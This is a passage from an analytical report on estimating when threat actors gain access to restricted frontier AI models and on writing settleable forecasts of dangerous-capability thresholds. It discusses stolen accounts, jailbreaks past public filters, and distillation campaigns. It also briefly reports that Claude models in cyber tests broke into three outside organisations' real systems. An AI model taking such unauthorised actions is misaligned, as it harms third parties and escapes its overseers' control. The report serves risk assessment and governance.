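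Raising w from 1% to 10% increases R to 0.22, cuts the median to about three years, and raises the chance in the first year to 20%. Someone who thinks the two values of w are equally likely should average the probabilities, not the medians. This gives a 12% chance in the first year and a median of about 6.6 years.

The value of w depends on the plans of both the thief and anyone the thief passes access to. Google's security company Mandiant found that one group had handed its access to another in 9% of the intrusions it investigated in 2025, up from 4% in 2022. According to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* (2026), the median time before a handover fell from more than eight hours to 22 seconds. These were intrusions into company networks, but someone who steals an AI account out of curiosity or for money could also pass it to a buyer with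 worse intentions.

The formula covers only the restricted version. An attacker might instead get past the public version's filters. Anthropic expected in May 2025 that a highly effective, publicly known jailbreak would be available on at most 10–20% of days. An attacker may also get enough help from a freely downloadable model. Either route could provide usable help sooner than a stolen account would.

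### Programme growth and faster detection

OpenAI says that "thousands" of security professionals take part in Daybreak, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* (2026). An n of 2,000 is therefore a realistic programme size, but the other values in the example are guesses.

If the programme tripled to 6,000 accounts and nothing else changed, R would only double, to 0.08, because the number of malicious applicants would stay the same. The median would fall to about nine years.

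If the number of accounts doubled every year, R would keep rising, and the exponent would be the sum of the rate over time instead of R·t. The median would then be about four and a half years, when the programme would have about 44,000 accounts. In practice, c would probably change too. OpenAI added identity and account security requirements for GPT-6 Cyber, which should lower c, but later customers may have weaker security than earlier ones.

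Faster detection lowers u. The best available figures are for dwell time, which Infosecurity Magazine's *High-Tech Sector Overtakes Finance as Top Target for Cyber-Attacks, Mandiant Reports* (2026) defines as the number of days an attacker is in a system before anyone detects them. Let d be the median dwell time and L the number of days of access that the threat actor needs. If the chance of detection is the same every day, then

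u = 2^(−L/d).

The next table applies this calculation to Mandiant's figures and keeps the remaining invented values. The figure from about 15 years ago comes from TechTarget's *News brief*.

| Intrusions | Median dwell time | u if the actor needs 30 days | Median wait if the actor needs 30 days | Median wait if the actor needs one day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detected internally, 2025 | About 9 days | 10% | 35 years | 3.7 years |
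| All, 2025 | 14 days | 23% | 15 years | 3.6 years |
| Reported by outsiders, 2025 | 25 days | 44% | 8 years | 3.6 years |
| Espionage, 2025 | 122 days | 84% | 4.1 years | 3.5 years |
| All, about 15 years ago | 416 days | 95% | 3.6 years | 3.5 years |

Faster detection helps a great deal against someone who needs a month of advice, as Anthropic assumed a weapons maker would, but hardly at all against someone who can get a working exploit in a day. For cyber thresholds, a developer would gain more by preventing thefts and rejecting malicious applicants.

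Dwell times for AI accounts could be quite different. IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities* (2026) reports that Anthropic says it has often banned accounts within two hours of the start of a distillation campaign. But such campaigns send enormous numbers of requests, and a thief who asks a few questions a day would be much harder to notice.

Using one value of u for both kinds of failure also favors the developer. The developer can detect a thief who behaves differently from the account's real owner, but a malicious applicant is the real owner. If every wrongly approved applicant kept access for long enough, while u stayed at 20% for thefts, R would be 0.12 and the median about six years.

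### One supplier, many accounts

The formula treats each compromise as a separate event, but a single breach can expose many accounts. @IT's *「90日間ログ保持」はもう古い VPNの脆弱性やActive Directoryを悪用するランサムウェアの実態と対策* (2026) describes attackers who broke into software suppliers, stole keys and used them to enter the systems of the suppliers' customers. The April leak of Mythos Preview also involved linked failures, because the data breach at Mercor that helped the forum group had begun with a compromised open-source tool, LiteLLM, according to Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos*.

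The ten compromises a year in the example could instead come from one supplier breach every ten years that exposed 100 accounts. Compromises would still average ten a year. Each breach would have a 63% chance of putting at least one account in a threat actor's hands, since 1 − 0.99^100 = 0.63. If all the accounts in a breach stayed open for the same length of time, the median wait would rise from 17 to about 21 years.

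Clustering can therefore delay the first useful failure, because when a threat actor gets five accounts in one breach, all five become available on the same day. The delay is not very reassuring, since several threat actors might gain access that day. Supplier breaches are also more likely to add to ordinary thefts than to replace them. Adding the same breach to the original example would shorten the median to about 13 years.

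Malicious applications can also come in groups. Anthropic's February 2026 report on distillation linked about 24,000 accounts to three Chinese laboratories. These were ordinary accounts, not approved ones, but one organisation could send many applicants to a trusted-access programme in the same way. OpenAI and Anthropic have said that some distillation campaigns used fraudulent accounts. If one false identity passed the programme's checks, others made by the same method might pass as well, so there could be a small chance of approving dozens at once even if v is low on average.

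### Attackers choose their targets

A programme-wide average for c can be misleading because a capable attacker does not pick accounts at random. Accounts in Daybreak Red are probably more useful to one than accounts in lower tiers. OpenAI says GPT-6 Cyber, which it first offered to a limited number of Red customers, outperforms GPT-6 Astra on most cyber tasks even when Astra does not refuse.

Suppose that 20 of the 2,000 accounts are both valuable and badly protected. Each has a 10% chance of being compromised in a year, and half of those compromises reach a threat actor. The other 1,980 accounts keep the original values. The average c rises only from 0.5% to 0.6%, but R rises from 0.04 to 0.24 and the median wait falls to about three years.

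The 20 accounts make so much difference because the accounts most likely to be stolen are also the most likely to reach a threat actor. R for a real programme is therefore best estimated by calculating n·c·w separately for each tier and for suppliers, then adding the results.

### Failures that come to light late

The formula gives the chance that a failure has happened, whether or not anyone knows about it. A threat actor could gain access in March, and the developer might not discover it until July. Until then, outsiders would reasonably but wrongly believe that no threat actor had the model.

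If failures took as long to find as Mandiant's espionage cases, half would still be undiscovered four months after they began, and about 13% after a year. Those figures are optimistic, because Mandiant can calculate dwell times only for intrusions that someone found.

By the time someone finds a failure, the records needed to date it may be gone. @IT reports that attackers using a hidden program called BRICKSTORM stayed in networks for about 400 days, so companies that kept logs for the usual 90 days could not find out how the attackers had got in. With Anthropic's 30-day retention, investigators who discovered a failure after six months might be able to establish that a threat actor had access, but not when that access began.

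A developer may also have the evidence without having looked at it. Anthropic began reviewing transcripts of its cyber tests on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its own models had broken into outside systems. *5 Things To Know On Anthropic Claude Autonomous Hack* (Alspach, 2026) reports that the review found Claude models had gained access to the real systems of three organisations. None of these cases involved an outsider stealing an account, but they show that a company can miss a serious incident in its own records until a competitor's disclosure prompts a search.

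### What one known incident says about c

An estimate of c from the Mythos Preview leak, the best-documented access failure for a restricted model, depends almost entirely on what one counts as an account. Nearly 50 organisations had been named as partners, and news of the leak came two weeks after the announcement. If each organisation counts as one account, that is about 1.9 account-years, and one incident would put the rate at about 50% a year. If 5,000 employees each count as an account, it is about 190 account-years, and the rate is about 0.5% a year.

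Both figures are probably too high, because the two weeks ended when the incident became public. Counting five months instead, with no further incidents, would cut them about tenfold, but any undiscovered incidents would raise them. The leak also may not belong in c, since the group got in through a contractor's access and not through a Glasswing partner. If it is included, n would have to cover suppliers' accounts as well.

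Better counting would still leave a wide range for c. With exactly one compromise in 2,000 account-years, the best estimate of c is 0.05%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.001% to 0.28%, a more than 200-fold difference.

One incident can still rule out very low estimates. Someone who expected one compromise in a thousand years across the whole programme would have put the chance of a leak in the first fortnight at about 1 in 26,000. They should now conclude that their estimate was wrong or that it left out suppliers.

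We can learn even less about w from the incident. TechRadar's *Mythos accessed by unauthorized users as Anthropic says 'We’re investigating'* also reported that the group had no malicious purpose. If so, not every compromise reaches a threat actor. But even if 95% did, the first known case would have a one in 20 chance of being harmless.

### Expected harm under different kinds of release

In July 2026, Anterola and colleagues proposed estimating how much harm a model would add in an average year, rather than when a threat actor first gets access. For each kind of attack, they multiply the number of attempts a year by the chance of success and the damage per success, then subtract the harm that would happen without AI. They add up the results for all kinds of attack.

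They then multiply the total by an exposure factor that depends on how the developer releases the model. Public access through a programming interface has a factor of 1. Open weights, which anyone can download and modify, have a factor of 2. A public model with safety filters has a factor between 0.45 and 0.60, depending on the attacker, and internal use has a factor close to zero.

For trusted access, the factor rises with the attacker's skill. Low-skilled criminals rarely pass identity checks, but a state could use a front company, an insider or a stolen account. The table shows the calculation for a model as capable as Mythos Preview:

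| Type of attack | Yearly harm with public access | Factor for trusted access | Yearly harm with trusted access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing and common malware | $26.4 billion | 0.001 | $26 million |
| Business email fraud and ransomware against small firms | $23.25 billion | 0.005 | $116 million |
| Ransomware and data theft against large companies | $18 billion | 0.009 | $162 million |
| Unknown flaws in hardened targets, and attacks through suppliers | $0.24 billion | 0.045 | $11 million |
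| Attacks on critical infrastructure or a whole country | $0.01 billion | 0.090 | $1 million |
| Total | $67.9 billion | | $0.32 billion |

On these figures, moving from trusted to public access would multiply the harm by about 200. If the expected-harm rule used a limit of $1 billion a year, the model would cross it with public access but not with trusted access. To stay below the limit, the developer would have to cut exposure to about 1.5% of the public level.

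Anterola and colleagues call the exposure factors "uncited author priors", meaning their own starting estimates, chosen for illustration. They present the 1.5% as a target for auditors to check and don't claim that any existing programme achieves it. If the true values of all five factors for trusted access were a little more than three times higher, the total would exceed $1 billion.

The dollar amounts also depend on an estimate that cybercrime costs $500 billion a year, with a 90% confidence interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. Over that range, the harm with trusted access runs from $0.06 billion to $0.63 billion. The figures leave out any benefit to defenders. If AI helped defenders prevent three-quarters of the added harm in the first two rows, the total harm with public access would fall to $30.7 billion. The conclusion that harm exceeds $1 billion with public access is therefore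 much better supported than the conclusion that it stays below $1 billion with trusted access.

An average also doesn't show when the harm would happen. An expected $0.32 billion a year could mean a steady series of small frauds or, at the R of 0.04 in the invented example, an $8 billion loss about once every 25 years. The access formula distinguishes these cases because it gives the chance of a first failure by a particular date, but it doesn't estimate the damage that would follow.

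### Why biology has no harm figure

Anterola and colleagues tried the same method on biological weapons and stopped before producing a number. For cyber attacks, breach reports and simulated networks give some evidence about how often attackers try, how often they succeed and what the damage costs. The modern base rate of sophisticated biological attacks is effectively zero. Experts can estimate how likely a novice would be to complete each step, but nobody can check those estimates against a record of real attempts.

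The calculation divides an attack into six stages, from planning to evading detection, and multiplies the chances of success at each stage. Language models mainly help with stages that depend on information. A large improvement in planning may barely change the overall chance of success if the attacker still cannot obtain or prepare the material. AI design tools and laboratory automation may be making it easier to obtain and prepare material, but no one has published agreed estimates of how much.

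The available tests do not fill the gap. Some written tests of planning are now so easy that they no longer distinguish between models. Anthropic's trials of whole plans are more relevant, but their results are uneven. Claude Opus 4 multiplied participants' scores by 1.82 and Opus 4.5 multiplied them by 1.97, just below Anthropic's warning level of two. Anthropic then judged Opus 4.6 slightly less helpful than Opus 4.5. The samples were small and the results had no margins of error, so the differences may be due to chance.

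To set a limit for biology, Anterola and colleagues would need experts to estimate how much AI helps with each stage of the practical work, using a method that several companies accept. The access formula does not need those estimates, because it covers only the time until a threat actor can use the model. Someone could apply it to a biology programme today but would have to supply their own values for c, w, m, v and u, since no developer has published them.

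## Writing a dated claim or forecast that can be settled

A forecast such as "a 4% chance within a year" is useful only if people can later agree on whether the event happened. For a dangerous capability, the forecaster therefore has to write down which model versions and users count, and how the capability will be dated, before anyone knows the outcome.

### A record that others can check

The table lists what to write down, using Mythos Preview and OpenAI's High threshold as an example.

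| Field | What to write | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard and threshold | The exact words, their source and the edition | Cyber attacks; OpenAI's High threshold, which a model can meet by "automating the discovery and exploitation of operationally relevant vulnerabilities"; edition in force in April 2026 |
| Underlying model | Its name and, if known, the snapshot | Claude Mythos Preview; snapshot unknown |
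| Configuration | The product or access programme | The version for Project Glasswing partners |
| Who had access | Approved users and any known unapproved ones | Nearly 50 organisations, and a small group without permission |
| Safeguards | Which were on, off or unknown | Cyber safeguards not specified |
| Evidence | Tests or incidents, and the version involved | Working exploits in 70.8% of attempts on a browser test that omitted some defences; flaws that partners found |
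| Dating rule | One of the five rules | First outside user |
| Date and uncertainty | The best estimate and what could move it | 7 April 2026, if the partners' version would write exploits |
| Last check for access failures | The date and the source | August 2026, Anthropic's Risk Report |

A forecast also needs a deadline and someone to decide the outcome. A statement that no criminal has used a model should give the date of the last check, which is easy to leave out, because the statement is only as reliable as the most recent search for such use.

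If a field can't be filled in, the claim may not be about a model crossing a threshold. On 10 November 2026, Anthropic told the US stock market regulator that it had met its threshold for AI doubling the pace of AI progress. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, quotes the company as saying its decision was "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress". In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated a day earlier, Anthropic said that this model had not met the threshold, though the company was uncertain about that.

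The record for that claim cannot name a model. According to Playtech's *Anthropic a declanșat alarma privind inteligența artificială capabilă să se îmbunătățească singură*, Anthropic had said only that it might be approaching the threshold in the 2 November version of the filing. The company changed its assessment over the next eight days, but not necessarily because of a new technical discovery. So 10 November is the date of a judgement about the company's progress, and it would be wrong to record it as the date Mythos 5.2 crossed the threshold.

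### What existing forecasts count

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* summarises a survey in which 46 experts and 22 leading generalist forecasters estimated the risk of a human-caused epidemic killing more than 100,000 people in 2028. The median expert estimate was 0.3%, or 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists on VCT, the virology test that Anthropic also uses.

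The VCT condition depends only on performance, so any tested version of a model could meet it, even one that nobody outside the developer could use. OpenAI's o3 had met it by April 2025, though most participants had not expected this to happen until after 2030. But the risk depends on who has the model, so an expert who imagined a public chatbot should have given a higher risk estimate than one who imagined a model available only to a few vetted laboratories.

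The institute also asked about "AI enabling 50% of non-experts to synthesize influenza". The median expert's estimate rose to 1.25% under this condition, but fell to 0.4% if AI companies also adopted measures against jailbreaks and the law required DNA suppliers to screen customers and orders. Asking about safeguards separately is a good way to distinguish ability from protection, although the 0.4% doesn't show how much of the reduction came from the AI safeguards.

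Forecasting sites have mostly asked what developers will announce. Metaculus' question *Will an AI system be reported by OpenAI as of December 31st* (2024) depended on whether OpenAI reported a "pre-mitigation score of High or higher on CBRN" (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons). "Pre-mitigation" means before safeguards, so the relevant version is close to a helpful-only one. In July 2025, OpenAI treated its ChatGPT agent as High in biology as a precaution, but said in the system card that it had no definitive evidence that the model met the threshold. Whether that counts as a "score of High" is debatable.

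A similar dispute arose over *Will Anthropic announce one of their AI systems is ASL-3*, a question on the prediction market Manifold. ASL-3 was Anthropic's name for a level of risk and its associated protections. The question required Anthropic to say "clearly, credibly, and without hedging" that a system was at that level. When Anthropic activated the protections for Claude Opus 4, the question's author planned to settle it as YES. A commenter then pointed out that Anthropic had not determined whether the model needed them, and the author held off.

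FutureSearch's *Will Anthropic make a formal public ASL-4-equivalent capability-threshold determination* avoids this dispute by also counting the "activation of equivalent next-tier safeguards". If Anthropic took the same precaution at the next level, FutureSearch's question would settle as YES, but a question worded like Manifold's would stay open. FutureSearch also counts a formal statement that a model has crossed CB-2, the automated research threshold or a cyber tier in Anthropic's separate Frontier Compliance Framework. The November filing did not settle the question because it did not name a model.

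Another Manifold question, *Will AI be able to provide an end-to-end plan for bioweapons production*, is unusually clear about which model versions count: "internal experiments with a private model can be sufficient demonstration". But a commenter doubted that a developer would announce such a result. A clearly worded question can still go unsettled if the only people with the evidence have reasons to keep it private.

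A restricted release would not be enough, on its own, to settle any of these forecasts:

| Forecast | Version that would settle it | What is needed besides a restricted release | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute, VCT condition | Any tested version | A score that matches the top team | Met by April 2025 |
| Metaculus, High rating | A version before safeguards | A report of the score by OpenAI | Deadline passed in December 2025 |
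| Manifold, ASL-3 | Any Anthropic system | An unhedged announcement | Unresolved in October 2025, before its December deadline |
| FutureSearch, ASL-4 | Any Anthropic model, or none if safeguards are enough | A formal statement or new safeguards | Open in November 2026; deadline May 2027 |
| Manifold, weapons plan | Any version, including a private one | A demonstration with the important details | Deadline at the end of 2026 |

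### One vague question rewritten as three

The question "When will an AI system give serious help with biological weapons?" doesn't specify which version of the system it means or whom the system would help. The timeline in Forecasting AI Futures' *AI and Biological Risk* also leaves out the version. Under "Now", it lists "AIs can support human experts in acquiring and deploying biological weapons", which could refer to the public products or to versions without safeguards.

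A forecaster who means only help for novices also has to state that, because help for experts might otherwise count. In the discussion of a Manifold question, *By the end of June 2025, will closed-source LLMs increase access*, a commenter noted that OpenAI had found its o1 models could help experts plan how to reproduce a known biological threat, but did not enable non-experts to create one. The commenter suggested that help for experts might be enough to settle the question.

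"Serious help" also needs a test, and the laboratory trial that the nonprofit Active Site ran with 153 novices is a reasonable starting point. Parry, Williams and colleagues report in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* that participants had eight weeks for three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Of those with AI, 5.2% completed all three, compared with 6.6% of those with only the internet, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

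The organisers had removed the biosecurity safeguards from some of the AI models, so refusals are a less likely explanation for the poor result. Because the other models kept their safeguards, the result does not describe any single configuration. Forecasters asked to imagine a later trial with success rates of 25% and 5% raised their median estimate of the risk of a large outbreak from 0.3% to 0.7%.

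Serious help could therefore mean that, in a published randomised trial of at least 150 novices, at least 25% of those using a version complete the three tasks, and that this is at least five times the share without AI. The vague question then becomes three:

1. Existence: by what date will any tested version of a model, released or not, give serious help?
2. Vetted access: by what date will an approved outside user, other than an evaluator, have a version of such a model with biology safeguards no stricter than those in the trial?
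3. Threat-actor access: by what date will a novice who wants to make a weapon be able to get equally unrestricted help from such a model for at least 30 days?

For threat-actor access, a public product counts from its first day if it gives that help and stays available for 30 days. A restricted version counts only if there is evidence that such a novice had access to it, and then from the first day of that access.

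Suppose a trial ends on 1 March 2027 with success rates of 27% with a helpful-only version of a model and 5% without AI. This settles whether the capability exists. On 1 June, the developer gives ten laboratories the same model with its biology safeguards lifted, which settles the question of vetted access. The question of threat-actor access remains open while the public version refuses the work and nobody gets past its filters. If investigators later find that an untrained would-be attacker used a laboratory's stolen API key from 10 August until mid-September, threat-actor access dates from 10 August.

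Many real reports would settle none of the three. In *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons*, McPhillips (2026) reports that Anthropic blocked several accounts whose use of its models could support bioweapons development. This is evidence that possible threat actors had used some version. To settle the threat-actor question, the report would also have to show who they were, how long they had access and whether that version gave serious help.

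A developer's release decisions can also lengthen the time between the answers. Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models on 30 November 2026. Such a pause does not in itself stop testing or restricted access, so a new model could settle the first two questions while the public still had only older models.

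The definition has weaknesses. Active Site gave the novices all the materials, so success would show laboratory skill, not the ability to build a weapon. The forecasters expected only 11% of the AI group to succeed in a 2030 repeat of the trial, so the existence question could stay unresolved for years while AI became very useful to trained scientists. A threshold about well-resourced teams, such as CB-2, would need a different test and its own three questions.

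### Rules for awkward cases

A secret government version should count from the day officials first used it for real work, but only once there is credible public evidence. Until then, the entry should be "none known". *The first Anthropic-trained AI system to qualify as ASL-3*, another Manifold question, addresses part of this problem. If Anthropic announced a policy that prevented it from disclosing the result, the question would settle as "N/A" after six months. That rule does not cover a secret that nobody has announced, so a forecast should also state what happens if no evidence appears by the deadline.

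If a developer suspends a release, even after a few days, the date of first use stands, as it does for Mythos 5, and the record gets an end date. But the threat-actor question above requires 30 days of access, so a three-day release would not count. For hacking, a single night of access should be enough. A suspension doesn't end access for users who have downloaded the weights.

When a developer narrows a filter so that it blocks less, the new configuration should be dated from that change rather than from the product's launch. For example, Anthropic's August update to Fable 5 would give a date for help with basic biology but not for help with dangerous viruses. If a developer tightens a filter, the period of access ends but its start date stays the same.

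The date of a precautionary designation should be recorded as the date on which the developer could no longer rule out a crossing, not as the date of the crossing itself. OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* acknowledges that the company's assessments rest on "hard-to-test assumptions" about how someone would make a weapon, and that it wants to act early because of the stakes. Forecasters can predict the designation itself in a separate question.

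Unauthorised access counts from the day it began, even if nobody finds out for months. A forecast of unauthorised access to Mythos Preview by 15 April 2026 would have seemed wrong until the leak became public six days after the deadline. Forecasts about access failures should therefore stay open to correction for perhaps a year after the deadline, though some failures may stay hidden for longer.

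### When to revise a date and when to add one

A date needs revising when new evidence shows it was wrong for the same threshold, model, configuration and rule. The evidence might be an earlier test that the developer had not published, or a correction like Anthropic's to its June system card. The old date should stay visible with the reason for the change, so that people can judge forecasts by what was known at the time.

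A second date is right when the old one is still correct but something else has happened, such as a new group gaining access or the developer changing the filters or the definition of the threshold. For example, Metaculus' *When will Anthropic first report that an AI system reached or surpassed* (2025) is about "CBRN risk level 4", the predecessor of CB-2, and stays open until 2036. If Anthropic announces that a model has reached CB-2, that should get its own record under the 2026 wording, and whether it also meets the 2025 wording should be judged separately.

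### The case for one headline date

When one capability has several dates, they are hard to compare, and people can pick the one that suits their argument. A developer can cite the latest to argue that its protections were in place on time, and a critic can cite the earliest. A law or company policy that requires action when a model crosses a threshold also needs a single date on which the duty begins.

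The choice of dating rule may hardly matter for long-range forecasts. It probably moves the date for GPT-6 Astra by only about a month, whereas most participants in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey predicted dates for the virology test that were more than four and a half years too late.

A single date will mislead anyone who needs a different one. Hospital staff who read that a model could write exploits by April may conclude that criminals had access to the model by then.

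If a claim can give only one date, the existence date is the best choice because it marks when stronger protections were due. The claim should also include the rule used to set that date and a note on access, as in "OpenAI found by 1 September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra had reached its Critical cyber threshold; the public version does not create exploits."
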